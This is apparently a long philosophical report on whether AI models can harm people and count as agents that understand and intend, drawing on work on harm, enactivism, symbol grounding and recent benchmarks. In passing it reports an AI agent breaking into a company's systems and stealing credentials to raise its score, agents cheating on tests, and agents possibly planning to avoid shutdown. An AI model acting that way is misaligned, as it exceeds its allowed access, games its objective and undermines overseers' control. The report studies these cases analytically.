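Let survival have a value of 1 and death a value of 0, and let the default be no treatment. If a patient dies after treatment 1, the treatment had no effect and the patient would have died anyway, so the harm is 0. A patient who dies after treatment 2 would have had a 50% chance of surviving without it, so the harm is 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5. Treatment 2 kills one patient in five, so its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 per patient treated. The expected benefit is 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 for treatment 2, so after subtracting the harm, both have a net benefit of 0.3 over no treatment. A program that compares only survival would rate them equally, but according to the paper, doctors systematically prefer treatment 1.

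The formula has no term for intention, knowledge or duty. Richens and his colleagues use "agent" to mean only whatever selects the action, and they allow that it may know nothing about what the person wants. They also call it trivial to extend the analysis to natural events, by letting *a* stand for an event instead of an action. A pill, an earthquake and a language model can all do harm under this definition.

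Choosing the default is difficult, and the choice can determine whether the same program counts as harming the same patients. If we compare the health software with having no scheme for extra care, the Black patients it passed over would not have received the care in that case either, so the formula gives a harm of zero and they only missed a benefit. If we compare it with a scheme that measured illness correctly, many of them are clearly worse off.

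### The car that steered into the fence

Tahzib thinks every leading non-moral account of harm counts some things as harms that aren't and misses others that are. Suppose someone buys a coffee to give to a stranger but drinks it instead. The stranger would have been better off with the coffee, so on the counterfactual account the buyer has harmed the stranger, which is absurd. Now suppose an attacker breaks one of a man's legs, but someone else would otherwise have broken both. The man is better off than he would have been, so on the same account the attacker has not harmed him, which also seems wrong.

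Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, offer a definition designed to handle both kinds of case. An event harms a person if it meets two conditions:

- The outcome is worse for the person than a default level of well-being.
- The event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The harm is "strict" if, in addition, the alternative would not have left the person even worse off. The stranger in the street had no reason to expect a coffee, so going without one does not put them below the default.

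Their main example is an autonomous car that detects a stationary car ahead on a highway. The system's standard procedure gives the driver, Bob, ten seconds to take control, but the cars will collide in eight. The software steers into the safety fence, injuring Bob. Let his outcome be worth 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the other car.

If the default action is doing nothing, the formula of Richens and colleagues gives max{0, 0 − 0.5}, or zero. By this measure the software did not harm Bob, because he would have been worse off if it had done nothing. Beckers and his colleagues reach a different answer because they use a more elaborate test of causation, which allows holding some of the actual facts fixed while imagining the event away. If we hold fixed the fact that Bob's car never hit the other one and remove the swerve, Bob is unhurt, so the swerve caused his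 injury. If being unhurt is also the default level, 0.5 falls below it and the software harmed him. The harm was not strict, because doing nothing would actually have led to 0, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified.

Bob disagrees. He says the software could have alerted him at once, and he would then have steered around the stationary car unhurt. If he is right about his driving, an alternative would have led to 1, and the harm was strict. The definition shows that Bob and the manufacturer disagree about how well he would have driven, though it can't settle that question.

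It may seem odd to imagine Bob's car heading straight for the other one without hitting it. Immerman describes a similar case in which someone pushes a pedestrian out of the path of a car, and the pedestrian falls and skins a knee. He thinks the push does no harm overall, because it leaves the pedestrian better off. Yet it has the same causal structure as Tahzib's broken leg, since in both cases a small injury replaces a larger one from another source. People probably judge the two differently because the pusher is trying to help and the attacker is not. That difference affects what we think of the person more than it affects the injury. Both victims are harmed in one respect but better off overall, and the same seems true of Bob, whether or not the software was trying to do anything.

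The two teams have criticised each other's definitions. Beckers and his colleagues imagine a doctor who prescribes a standard drug that sets off a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If the default action is to follow the clinical guidelines, the doctor took it, and the formula of Richens and his colleagues yields no harm. This is a danger with models, because a company could make its approved system the default, and then no injury the system caused would count as harm. Comparing the drug with no treatment, as in the example of the two treatments, could avoid the problem. Richens and his colleagues answer that the rival definition sometimes counts harmless actions as harmful, and that nobody can compute it except in simple cases. Bob's case is simple enough to compute, but a long conversation with a chatbot may not be.

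Beckers and his colleagues admit that people will also disagree about the default level of well-being. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but may not harm one in a European country where nobody expects them. What people can reasonably expect is close to what others owe them, so setting the default requires some of the moral theory that Raz wanted. But this moral judgment concerns the victim's expectations and requires nothing of the source of the harm. If patients can reasonably expect a scheme for the sick to select people by how ill they are, the health software harmed those it passed over, even though it had no duties and did not understand illness.

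On the counterfactual and causal accounts, and in what Feinberg calls the ordinary sense, a model can therefore harm someone without having any agency. It cannot do so on the definitions that require a wrong, although a person or a company can do harm through it. A regulator who combines Lyons's reading of Mill with a non-moral definition has to show only that the loss is serious and that restricting somebody would prevent it. A regulator who follows Tunick and Feinberg also has to find a person or a company that caused the loss and did wrong, but neither regulator has to show that the model is an agent.

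## Agency, and what makes it grounded

A program can do harm without being an agent, but its agency still affects whether its operator can shift the blame and whether the program has a liberty to protect. Computer scientists use the word "agent" loosely. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher Christian List, cites a textbook that describes its subject as agents, meaning systems that sense their surroundings and act. That definition would cover an automatic door. Philosophers usually require more, though they disagree about how much more.

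### List's three conditions

List defines an intentional agent as something that has states representing how things are, has goals, and can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in light of what it represents. Someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea and goes to get some meets all three conditions, and the belief and desire together explain why they go.

Few other things can report their beliefs, so List also uses a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Something counts as an agent if observers can predict a great deal of its behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. Corporations pass this test because economists explain what firms do by treating them as pursuing profit. A volcano doesn't, since physics predicts its behaviour better. List argues that if our best theories can't do without a property, we have a provisional reason to think it is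 real. On this view, we have the same kind of reason to think companies really are agents as we have to think gravity is real.

A bacterium also passes, since it detects chemicals and swims towards nutrients and away from poisons. The thermostat is a borderline case. It meets all three conditions in a minimal sense, because its sensor tracks the temperature, its dial holds a target and it can switch on the boiler. But a heating engineer who already knows the circuit learns nothing from the claim that the thermostat "wants" the room to be at 20 degrees.

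A chatbot that answers one question also passes, though not by much. People can best predict its reply by assuming it aims to be helpful, but it can only produce text. The agent in the 2026 break-in is a much clearer case. Nobody could make sense of its thousands of actions by working through the probability of each token, but we can explain why it looked for credentials if we assume it was trying to raise its score.

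Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, would add that an agent needs some unity of purpose. A guest at a buffet may hold back because friends would disapprove of greed, but one who gorged one minute and fasted to impress them the next would get neither a good meal nor their respect. Tests based on behaviour already require some coherence, because observers can't attribute stable goals to something that keeps undoing its own work. The agent in the break-in had this coherence for days. But two copies of one model will work against each other if their users give them opposite instructions, so the unity seems to belong to a particular run and not to the weights.

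### Dung's profile

List's conditions give a yes or a no, which puts a bacterium and a multinational company in the same class. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, instead grades a system on five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness: at a minimum, the system seeks or maintains certain states in many situations and despite disturbances. At a higher level, it estimates separately what each action would lead to and how good that would be, and picks the action with the best expected result. A creature of habit only repeats what has worked before.
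- Autonomy: the system starts its own activity, unlike a television. It has more autonomy if it relies on learning more than on what its designer or its genes built in, and if it can develop new goals.
- Efficacy: the system changes the world without needing someone else to carry out its work.
- Planning: the system has learned that a step can be worth taking only because of what it makes possible later.
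- Acting for reasons: the system has beliefs, and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them. Dung calls this dimension intentionality.

A system with no goal-directedness scores zero on everything else, so a robot that moves at random isn't an agent, however freely it moves. None of the five requires consciousness by definition, although Dung leaves open whether some forms of agency depend on it in practice. Dung discusses bacteria and chatbots directly. Applying the same definitions to the other cases gives roughly this:

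| | Goal-directedness | Autonomy | Efficacy | Planning | Acting for reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Minimal at most | Minimal at most | Low | None | None |
| Bacterium | Minimal | Minimal | Some | None | None |
| Corporation | High | High | High | High | Yes, through its managers |
| Chatbot answering one question | Minimal | None, as it waits for a prompt | None, as a reader must act | Slight | Disputed |
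| AI agent of 2026 | Minimal or higher | Needs an instruction, then runs for days | High within computer systems | High | Disputed |

The AI agent does well on planning because stolen credentials are useful only for what they open later. Its efficacy is harder to grade because the break-in involved no robot but affected a real company. Dung reserves the top of the efficacy scale for systems that act on the physical world, and gives a low score to a program that acts only inside a video game. The entry on reasons is uncertain because the reasons a model writes out before it acts may not be what causes it to act, which is a question for tests of intent.

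The last two rows can describe the same weights. A company may release a model as a chatbot, and a customer may then connect it to a browser and a command line and leave it to work overnight. So whether a model is an agent depends partly on the software around it, and a regulator who examined only the weights could miss most of the relevant evidence.

The first two rows are nearly identical, yet many people would say that a bacterium is trying to do something and a thermostat is not. If there is a real difference between them, Dung's dimensions don't capture it.

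### Meanings and goals of the system's own

One way to describe the missing difference is that the bacterium's agency is grounded. "Grounded agency" has no standard definition. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, use "grounding" for what a system gains when feedback from the world corrects it. Their example is smart glasses that monitor someone doing a task and adjust their instructions to what the person does. This report uses a stricter definition, under which agency is grounded if its meanings and goals are the system's own and not just assigned to it by makers, users or observers.

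A red oil light on a dashboard means that the oil is low because engineers wired it that way and drivers read it that way. It means nothing to the car, so its meaning is only lent. Whether a chatbot's words also have only lent meaning is the problem of symbol grounding, which belongs with the question of understanding. A goal can also be lent, as when a driver sets a satnav for Leeds and the satnav has no stake in getting there.

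A system may have goals of its own without understanding the words it uses, and the reverse is also possible. A parrot that says "good morning" may attach no meaning to the words, but its desire for seeds is its own. A household robot might learn what cups are by handling thousands of them, yet fetch one only because somebody told it to.

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* that current AI systems lack even basic agency. They require an agent to respond to its environment, act without constant direction and change through experience. A bacterium does this as it continually adjusts its course to survive. Machine learning systems, they say, work within the "rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives" and can't shape how they engage with the world. On this view, a model trained to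 maximise a score can't reject that goal. They compare such systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, whose values others imposed on them.

"Pre-programmed" poorly describes the agents of 2026. Nobody wrote a rule for the model to break into another company, and it adapted to each result. Chai and Railton also describe methods that let agents adapt their reasoning during a task. But Formosa and colleagues could accept all this and reply that the operator's instruction to score well still set the direction of the whole attack.

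The philosopher Tom Cochrane makes that reply in more detail in Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?* (2026). He accepts that AI agents develop complex and unexpected sub-goals, but calls these "literally meaningless" apart from the aims humans set. A footballer who runs past a defender achieves something only because he wants to score. In the same way, stealing credentials made sense only as a way to get the high score the operator had asked for. Chai and Railton agree that, for now, humans mostly supply the final goals and AI agents choose only the sub-goals and plans. They think this is true of current systems but not of agency in general, since people and animals also revise their final goals.

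However, people often take their goals from others. A courier who delivers a parcel because a dispatcher said so is plainly an agent. This seems to be because the courier also has goals the dispatcher didn't supply, such as paying the rent, and might abandon the parcel to pursue them. So Cochrane needs to show that a model has no further goals of this kind. Training may well leave a model with lasting tendencies that no user asked for, such as refusing certain requests. Whether those tendencies would be the model's goals or its makers' is a question about autonomy.

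The bacterium is a more serious problem for Formosa and colleagues, because it can't revise its objectives either. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the way a single-celled organism reacts to light seems to depend entirely on what kind of organism it is, not on anything it has learned as an individual. Evolution set the bacterium's goals at least as firmly as a company sets a model's. If a system must shape its own objectives to be an agent, the bacterium is not one. But Formosa and colleagues count it as one, so they need another sense in which its goals are its own.

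### The argument from self-maintenance

Enactivism, a school of thought in biology and cognitive science, offers such a sense. Enactivists hold that a living thing's goals are its own because it has to keep itself going. They build on the work of Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who called what makes a system alive "autopoiesis" (self-production). *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint* explains that an autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces the components it needs to continue. A bacterium uses nutrients to build its membrane and enzymes, which let it take in more nutrients. *The Enactive Approach to Habits* adds that the circumstances are precarious. The bacterium falls apart if it stops this work.

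This makes some things good for the bacterium and others bad, whatever anyone thinks about them. According to *Interrogating artificial agency*, enactivists conclude that a system's goals are its own because they help keep it alive. The thermostat has no goals in this sense, since a cold room doesn't damage it.

Applied to models, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A goal is a system's own only if success or failure matters to the system itself.
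2. Success or failure can matter to a system only if the system has to keep itself in existence by its own activity.
3. Current models don't keep themselves in existence.
4. So current models have no goals of their own.

The third step is hard to deny. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that a language model depends on people and equipment outside it for its existence and maintenance. Its weights sit on a disk and do nothing to preserve themselves. A pet goldfish also depends on its owner for food and clean water, but its own cells use the food to build and repair its body.

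The same work says that language models never realise their mistakes unless prompted. AI agents now often read an error message, find the fault in their own code and try again, so this is no longer a good objection to them. An enactivist can still reply that the fault is an error only relative to the task, and that nothing bad happens to the model if the code never runs.

Chai and Railton warn that AI agents may make plans to stop people from turning them off. This looks like self-preservation, but in their account an agent does it so that nobody interferes with the goals it is pursuing. Staying on is a means to finishing the task, and once the task is done the agent may have no reason to stay on. For a bacterium, by contrast, staying alive is the goal, and swimming towards food is a means to it.

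Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, also concludes that AI agents act for purposes imposed from outside, even when their goals conflict with what people want from them. So disobedience alone doesn't show that a model has a purpose of its own. An agent that cheats on a test may be following the instruction to score well more literally than its operator intended.

The second step of the argument is much less secure. A hunger striker's goal may lead to death, yet few goals are more fully a person's own. An enactivist can reply that the mind that formed this goal developed from simpler processes that kept a body alive. That is presumably how humans came to have goals, but it leaves open whether something could acquire them in another way.

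### Companies, artificial creatures and degrees

Corporations are the usual counterexample to the view that only living things can be agents. In a *Q&A* interview with Franklin and Rachman (2026), List says that group agents such as companies were arguably the first artificial agents people created. Chai and Railton point out that a corporation can outlive all its members, own property that belongs to none of them and pay fines as a unit. It has no unified self, and they think the law could regulate AI agents and hold them accountable much as it does corporations.

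This is a good reply to anyone who says only organisms can pursue goals. It is less convincing as an example of grounded agency without life, because a company's goals come from founders, shareholders and staff, who are alive and care about the results. A company also maintains itself to some extent, by replacing people who leave and earning enough to avoid bankruptcy. An enactivist could therefore say that the company's agency comes from living people, or that the company is a little like an organism.

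Artificial systems that maintain themselves would be a better test. *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search* looks for patterns that hold together and respond to their surroundings in cellular automata, which are simulated grids whose cells follow simple local rules. *Mind the matter* discusses a proposal by Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio to build robots out of soft, fragile materials, whose bodies stay viable only within narrow limits. If a robot like that had to find power and avoid damage to survive, an enactivist would have to accept that its goals were its own or explain why only metabolism counts. Shea doesn't tie purposes to biology, and sees "tiny hints" that AI systems could move in this direction.

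*From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* describes today's AI agents as "enactive machines" because they construct goals as they operate. This seems premature. Cochrane accepts that agents construct sub-goals, but enactivists care whether failing to reach those goals affects the system itself.

Another reply is that agency comes in degrees, so nobody should expect a single point at which it becomes genuine. Chai and Railton give low but real scores for agency to a sponge larva, which swims towards light and looks for a place on the reef to settle, and to a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room and starts up when the floor is dusty. By this standard, Formosa and colleagues are too sweeping when they deny that current systems have genuine agency, since an AI agent can plan far better than any bacterium.

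*Generative models of living development* suggests a way to grade claims about agency. A system has "agentic functionality" if it coordinates sensing and action around goals, and "agency-like organization" if it also maintains itself and has norms and a history as an individual. The paper reserves "genuine agency" for systems with a first-person point of view. The AI agents of 2026 clearly have agentic functionality but little agency-like organization, and there is no agreed test for a first-person point of view.

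Having goals of one's own may also be a matter of degree, and it needn't increase with ability. Some robot vacuums drive back to their chargers when the battery runs low. They can't repair themselves, but recharging keeps them running for another hour, and the agent in the break-in did less than that to sustain its own weights. If the enactivists are right, such a vacuum is slightly closer to having a goal of its own than the agent is, even though the agent can break into a company's computers.

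For a government that wants to prevent harm, an agent's ability matters much more than whether its goals are its own, since an agent that can do very little, such as a robot vacuum, poses little danger. Having its own goals matters more to an agent's claim to liberty, because Mill objected to using power against someone's will. If all of an agent's goals come from its operator, shutting it down would seem to override only the operator's will.

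Lent goals also weaken the operator's excuse that an independent agent came between the instruction and the damage, because the agent was pursuing the operator's own goal. The operator might not have that excuse even if the agent had goals of its own. If an owner trains a dog to steal sausages from a butcher, the dog wants the sausages for itself, but the butcher will still expect the owner to pay for them.

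## Understanding: whether words and actions mean anything to a model

Suppose a tourist asks how to say "thank you" in the local language, and a prankster teaches them an obscene insult, which they repeat to a waiter. Like the person whose switch set off an unforeseen explosion, the tourist could not have known that the act would hurt anyone, and few people would blame either of them.

A chatbot that generates the same insult might have a stronger version of this excuse. The tourist understands other words and can quickly learn this one. But if no word or action means anything to a model, it can never understand that something it does will hurt a person. It could still harm people, but blaming it would make no more sense than blaming an earthquake.

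### A thermometer and a thought about a dog

Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean being about something, which has little to do with doing things on purpose. Keshet gives the example of someone who sees a dog in a yard and thinks, "There is a dog in the yard." The thought is about the dog and means something to the person who has it, regardless of how anyone else interprets it, so its intentionality is intrinsic. A thermometer that shows 22°C also seems to be about the temperature of the room, but only because people built it and read it that way, so its intentionality is derived. The person can also be mistaken about the dog, while a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is only broken.

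A chatbot's output has at least derived intentionality, since users read it as being about things such as recipes or tax forms. Keshet argues that it has no other kind, and that models therefore can't be responsible for what they do. He draws on two older arguments, by the philosopher John Searle and the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad.

### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, which he can't read. He looks up the shapes, copies out the shapes that the rules prescribe and passes them back. The answers are so good that the people outside think they are writing to a native speaker, yet Searle doesn't understand a word. The argument runs as follows:

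1. A computer program only handles symbols according to their shape.
2. Understanding a language requires grasping what its symbols mean.
3. Handling symbols by their shape is not enough to grasp what they mean, as the man in the room illustrates.
4. So running a program is not enough for understanding.

The best-known answer is the systems reply. Its proponents accept that the man doesn't understand Chinese but argue that the whole system, made up of the man, the rulebook and his notes, might understand it, just as a Chinese speaker understands the language although no single brain cell does. Searle responded that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese even though he would then contain the whole system.

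That response is not decisive. Someone who had memorised such rules could answer a question in Chinese about the way to the hospital but not the same question in English. The story doesn't show that one head cannot contain an understanding its owner lacks, though that would be strange. The third premise therefore rests mostly on intuition, and few people have reliable intuitions about a rulebook too long to imagine.

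Functionalism, a theory in the philosophy of mind, gives the systems reply more support. Functionalists define a mental state by what causes it and what it causes, not by what it is made of. A belief that there is milk in the fridge is roughly the state that seeing the milk produces and that sends a thirsty person to the fridge. A program whose states played the same roles would have beliefs too. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't show that a system's states mean anything to it. This is true, but most functionalists require more than that. A huge table of stored answers could match a person's outputs without containing anything like a belief, so a functionalist also has to examine what happens inside the model.

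### The dictionary and the octopus

Harnad's symbol grounding problem (1990) is narrower than Searle's. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) explain that Harnad left understanding aside and asked how a machine's symbols could have any meaning of their own. He imagined trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each entry leads only to more entries.

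Harnad's first premise is that a symbol has its own meaning only if something connects it to what it stands for. His second is that a definition connects a symbol only to other symbols. If a system has only symbols and rules for combining them, then nothing connects its symbols to what they stand for, and they have meaning only for the people who interpret them. Harnad was writing about programs with hand-written rules. He thought the problem could be solved by linking the symbols to sensory representations of objects, and that neural networks might be able to provide those links.

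Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar case against language models in 2020, two years before ChatGPT:

1. Meaning is a relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate with them.
2. A model trained only on text has access to the words and not to the intentions.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from one side of it alone.
4. So a model trained only on text can't learn meaning.

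They illustrated this with two English speakers on separate desert islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually cuts the line and impersonates one of the speakers. It manages small talk, but it should fail when the other speaker asks how to build a coconut catapult, because it has never come across a coconut or anything else the words refer to.

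This prediction has not held up well. Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed out in 2023 that language models often gave plausible answers to such questions, so in their version of the story the octopus is never discovered. Bender and Koller could still say that it attaches no meaning to its messages, but they would need an argument that doesn't rely on the octopus failing the catapult question.

Their opening premise is also open to dispute. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, note that it assumes meaning depends on something outside language. On a rival theory, a word gets its meaning from the inferences it supports, such as the step from "dog" to "animal", and text is full of these. They doubt that this theory fits language models. The theory seems most plausible for words like "and" and "therefore", which don't stand for anything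 in the world, and least plausible for words for physical objects, such as "coconut".

### How training could connect words to the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that connections between words are not enough for a word like "coconut". Language models work with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of symbols, but links between lists of numbers leave the same gap, which is why they speak of a vector grounding problem. They distinguish five things that researchers mean by "grounding":

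- Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it stands for, as "Paris" is connected to the city.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to sights, sounds and movements, such as the feel of kicking a football.
- Relational grounding connects it to other words, as "bachelor" is connected to "unmarried".
- Communicative grounding is the work that two speakers do to make sure they mean the same thing.
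- Epistemic grounding connects it to stored information, such as a medical database.

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds of grounding connect one representation to another. This applies even to Harnad's own solution, because a picture of a coconut is another representation, and we still need to explain how it comes to be about coconuts. They imagine a model trained on recordings of everything that millions of people have seen, heard and done. Its words would be richly linked to sights and sounds, but it would only predict the next stretch of a recording, much as a language model predicts the next stretch of text.

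Philosophers who study how brain states come to be about things usually look for a causal condition and a historical one. The state must carry information about something, as smoke does about fire, and the organism must use that information. Evolution or learning must also have given the state a function, which makes it possible for the state to be wrong. For example, evolution selected some cells in the visual cortex because they respond to edges. If such a cell fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents the scene.

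Coelho Mollo and Millière think a language model can have both the causal link and the history. The causal link runs through people, who have handled coconuts and written about them. Few of us have been near enriched uranium, but we can talk about it because we learned the word from people who have. The history comes from training. Pre-training gives a model only the task of predicting text. But when developers train it further on human ratings, and the raters mark answers for truthfulness, its success starts to depend on facts about the world. Whether "Canberra is the capital of Australia" earns a good mark, for example, depends on which city is the capital. A model that then gives a false answer has failed at something training shaped it to do, which makes it more like the person who is mistaken about the dog than like the broken thermometer.

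One weakness in this argument is that raters reward what they believe. They give a convincing falsehood the same mark as a truth, so the job that training gives the model might be to satisfy raters. Training with automatic checks partly avoids this, because code runs or crashes whatever anyone believes about it. A child's words have meaning for the child even though teachers choose which sentences to correct. Similarly, the developers' choice of what to reward doesn't by itself show that the job is theirs and not the model's, in the way that the satnav's destination is the driver's.

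The argument makes a good case that some of a model's internal states are about things in the world, and not just because users interpret them that way. Keshet's definition of intrinsic intentionality also requires that the state have meaning for the system that has it. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that models meet this requirement, and they think grounding alone is probably not enough for understanding. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the question of what grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Grounding at least removes one reason for denying that models understand, because critics can no longer simply assume that a model's words have no connection to the world.

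### Pictures and robots

Keshet writes that language models work in a "closed symbolic domain", where tokens are defined only by other tokens. That description fits a model trained on text alone. Many current models also process pictures, but Keshet argues that their grounding remains limited because text dominates what they generate. Recent tests show more precisely how limited it is.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers came from errors of visual perception, most often misjudging a position, direction or path, or miscounting objects. The researchers included pictures with 58% of the questions and kept only questions that some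 earlier model had failed, so the 73% describes where models go wrong, not how often.

Extra reasoning helped very little with pictures. The strictest measure required a model to answer four versions of a question correctly on all four tries each. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its score on this measure fell from 97.5% to 55.1% for mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% for vision tasks. Presumably, longer reasoning can't recover a detail the model missed in the picture.

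Vision therefore connects models to the world, though weakly. In 40% of wrong answers, the model was off by one or got a single element wrong. A model that counts six keys on a ring of seven has taken most of its answer from the picture. Keshet's view gets more support from the 8% of wrong answers in which a model solved a well-known puzzle instead of the altered one it was given, or accepted a false premise. People make this kind of mistake too. When asked about a treaty-making event that never happened, three of the four people who answered named a real treaty.

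Other tests find similar weaknesses. *HumanSightBench* (2026) contains 2,876 picture questions that people find easy, and models consistently do badly on some kinds. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failed first attempts by 24 models. It attributed 53% to perception, only 5% to faulty logic, and 41% to failing to infer something the picture did not show, such as an earlier event, a motive or the number of objects behind an obstacle.

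A robot also lets a model affect the world and receive the results. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) reported that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's movements directly. The best one completed 5.5% of kitchen tasks with a simulated arm. Models did much better when they supervised a separate program already trained to move the robot, and newer models were better at recognising when a proposed movement would fail. In simple tasks such as balancing a pendulum, newer models improved mainly on their later attempts, after receiving the results of earlier ones.

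Progress since then has been fast. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second at controlling robots, ahead of every system designed for the purpose. Playground also found that, across five benchmarks, the share of tasks at which the best system succeeds in at least four out of five attempts rose from a quarter to 43% within three months. Newer tests also check whether a model can apply what it has learned to new settings. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises a task five times, keeps only the notes and code it has written, and then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting.

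Some failures show that a model can name an object without knowing what to do with it. A Chinese news report from October 2026, 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, describes a model that identified a cooking pot correctly but made the robot grip it awkwardly. Once the instructions mentioned the handles, the robot lifted the pot with both hands. A person who needed that hint would seem to know about pots only from reading.

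Searle answered the robot objection by imagining that some of the Chinese symbols came from a camera and that others moved a robot's arms. He said the man in the room would still understand nothing. No test score can refute this, since Searle already assumes perfect performance. But the robot results do count against the claim that models are closed off from the world, because whether the robot keeps its grip on the pot depends on the pot.

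Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that only human users can make a model's output correct or incorrect, however capable the model becomes. This is plausible when a model writes a poem, but less so when it drops a pot it was moving. Fenoglio could reply that dropping the pot is a failure only because somebody wanted it moved. That is a good point about whose goal it was, but the model still has to track where the pot is in order to move it.

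### Looking inside the model

Functionalists want to know whether a model has states that keep track of things, and researchers have found some. Freire and colleagues describe a study in which Li and colleagues trained a small language model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and its behaviour changed when the researchers altered this representation. Another study found that models in the Llama 2 family encode where places are and when events happened. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment in which the language model GPT-3 was given a few colour names paired with numerical codes and could then produce good codes for other colours.

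Such findings are easy to overinterpret because, as Freire and colleagues warn, a model may not use the information researchers can extract from it. A tracker can work out a hiker's route from the mud on a boot, but the boot makes no use of the mud. Altering the model from inside, as in the Othello study, is a better test because it shows whether the representation affects the model's output.

Later work has applied this method to much larger models. In a 2025 experiment that Fenoglio discusses, Jack Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into a model and checked whether the model's reports about its own state changed to match. They sometimes did, but not reliably. Fenoglio accepts that such results reveal causes inside the model but denies that they make it a participant in human practices of giving reasons. This objection is about whether a model can answer for what it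 generates, so a model could still represent a great deal even if Fenoglio is right.

Models' behaviour also suggests understanding. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model played unfamiliar games without instructions. It expressed each game's mechanics as logical rules, developed a shorthand to track what was happening, and needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It could hardly have done this just by repeating familiar text, though these results don't directly show what happens inside the model.

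### Predicting a harm, naming it and seeing why it matters

Suppose a language model controls a household robot that is about to put a pan of boiling soup on the edge of a table, beside a toddler. The model might predict that the pan will fall and burn the child. It might also apply the word "harm" correctly, to the burn but not to the child's annoyance at having to move. Or it might grasp why the burn matters, so that the child's pain is a reason to put the pan somewhere else. People often call each of these abilities "understanding harm", but a system could have some without the others.

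The evidence is strongest for prediction. The robot tests and the unfamiliar games both require a model to predict the results of an action, and newer models do this well in many settings. They are less reliable at noticing what is in a scene. In *Humanity's First Exam*, partly hidden or overlapping objects played a part in 16% of the failures. A model might fail to predict the burn because the toddler was half hidden behind a chair, even if it could describe what boiling soup does to skin.

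Applying the word correctly is harder, because many words for harm combine a description with a judgment. *Machine Understanding of Harms* (Jebari and Greenberg, 2026) gives the examples "puncture", "crush" and "poison". "Poison" describes a particular way of affecting someone's body and also implies that this is bad for them. Jebari and Greenberg use language models to help human analysts list the objects, mechanisms and circumstances that such verbs involve, so that robots can watch for them. This suggests that models have learned much about how people use these words, although the analysts still direct the work.

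In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) examined Delphi, an earlier and cruder model trained on people's judgments of everyday situations. For drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, it answered "It's bad". The drink would harm the drinker, but Talat and colleagues point out that drinking it isn't unethical. Mill would add that nobody may use force to stop an adult from drinking it. Talat and colleagues expected that such a model would only mimic the people who supplied its training data.

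Current models can explain the difference between harming oneself and harming others, but it is hard to tell whether they reached a good answer by working through the case or by repeating a familiar answer. Freire and colleagues also cite evidence that language models sometimes fail to recognise when human values are violated. So although models can apply the word "harm" correctly in many ordinary cases, their answers in unusual ones deserve less trust.

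There is little evidence that any model understands why harm matters. A chatbot can movingly explain why nobody should burn a child, but it may be drawing on the countless explanations of that kind in its training text. Freire and colleagues argue that good answers about moral situations don't show that a model has the concern that would lie behind a person's answers. Even if models can't feel pain, that alone may not prevent them from understanding harm, since people born unable to feel pain can still understand why others avoid burns. But these people have other things to lose, such as friends or the use of a hand, and can work out from these why an injury matters to someone. It is not clear what a model with nothing of its own at stake could reason from instead.

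A toddler who hits a baby may know that the baby will cry, and may even call hitting naughty, without understanding why the crying matters. Current models may be in a similar position, although, unlike a toddler, they can also explain how to treat a burn.

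## Intent: whether a model acts on purposes

A toddler who hits a baby usually means to hit it, even without understanding why the crying matters. So a being can act on purpose before it can grasp the harm it does, and a model might too. To find out, we have to separate what a model aims at from the other effects of its behaviour.

### The burning garage

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give the example of a man who sets fire to his own garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy a neighbour's car. The money is his end, and burning the garage is his means, which he wants only because it leads to the money. The loss of the car is a side effect, which he foresees but does not need in order to get the money. If a spark also drifted across the road and burned down a barn, which he had no reason to expect, that loss would be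 an accident.

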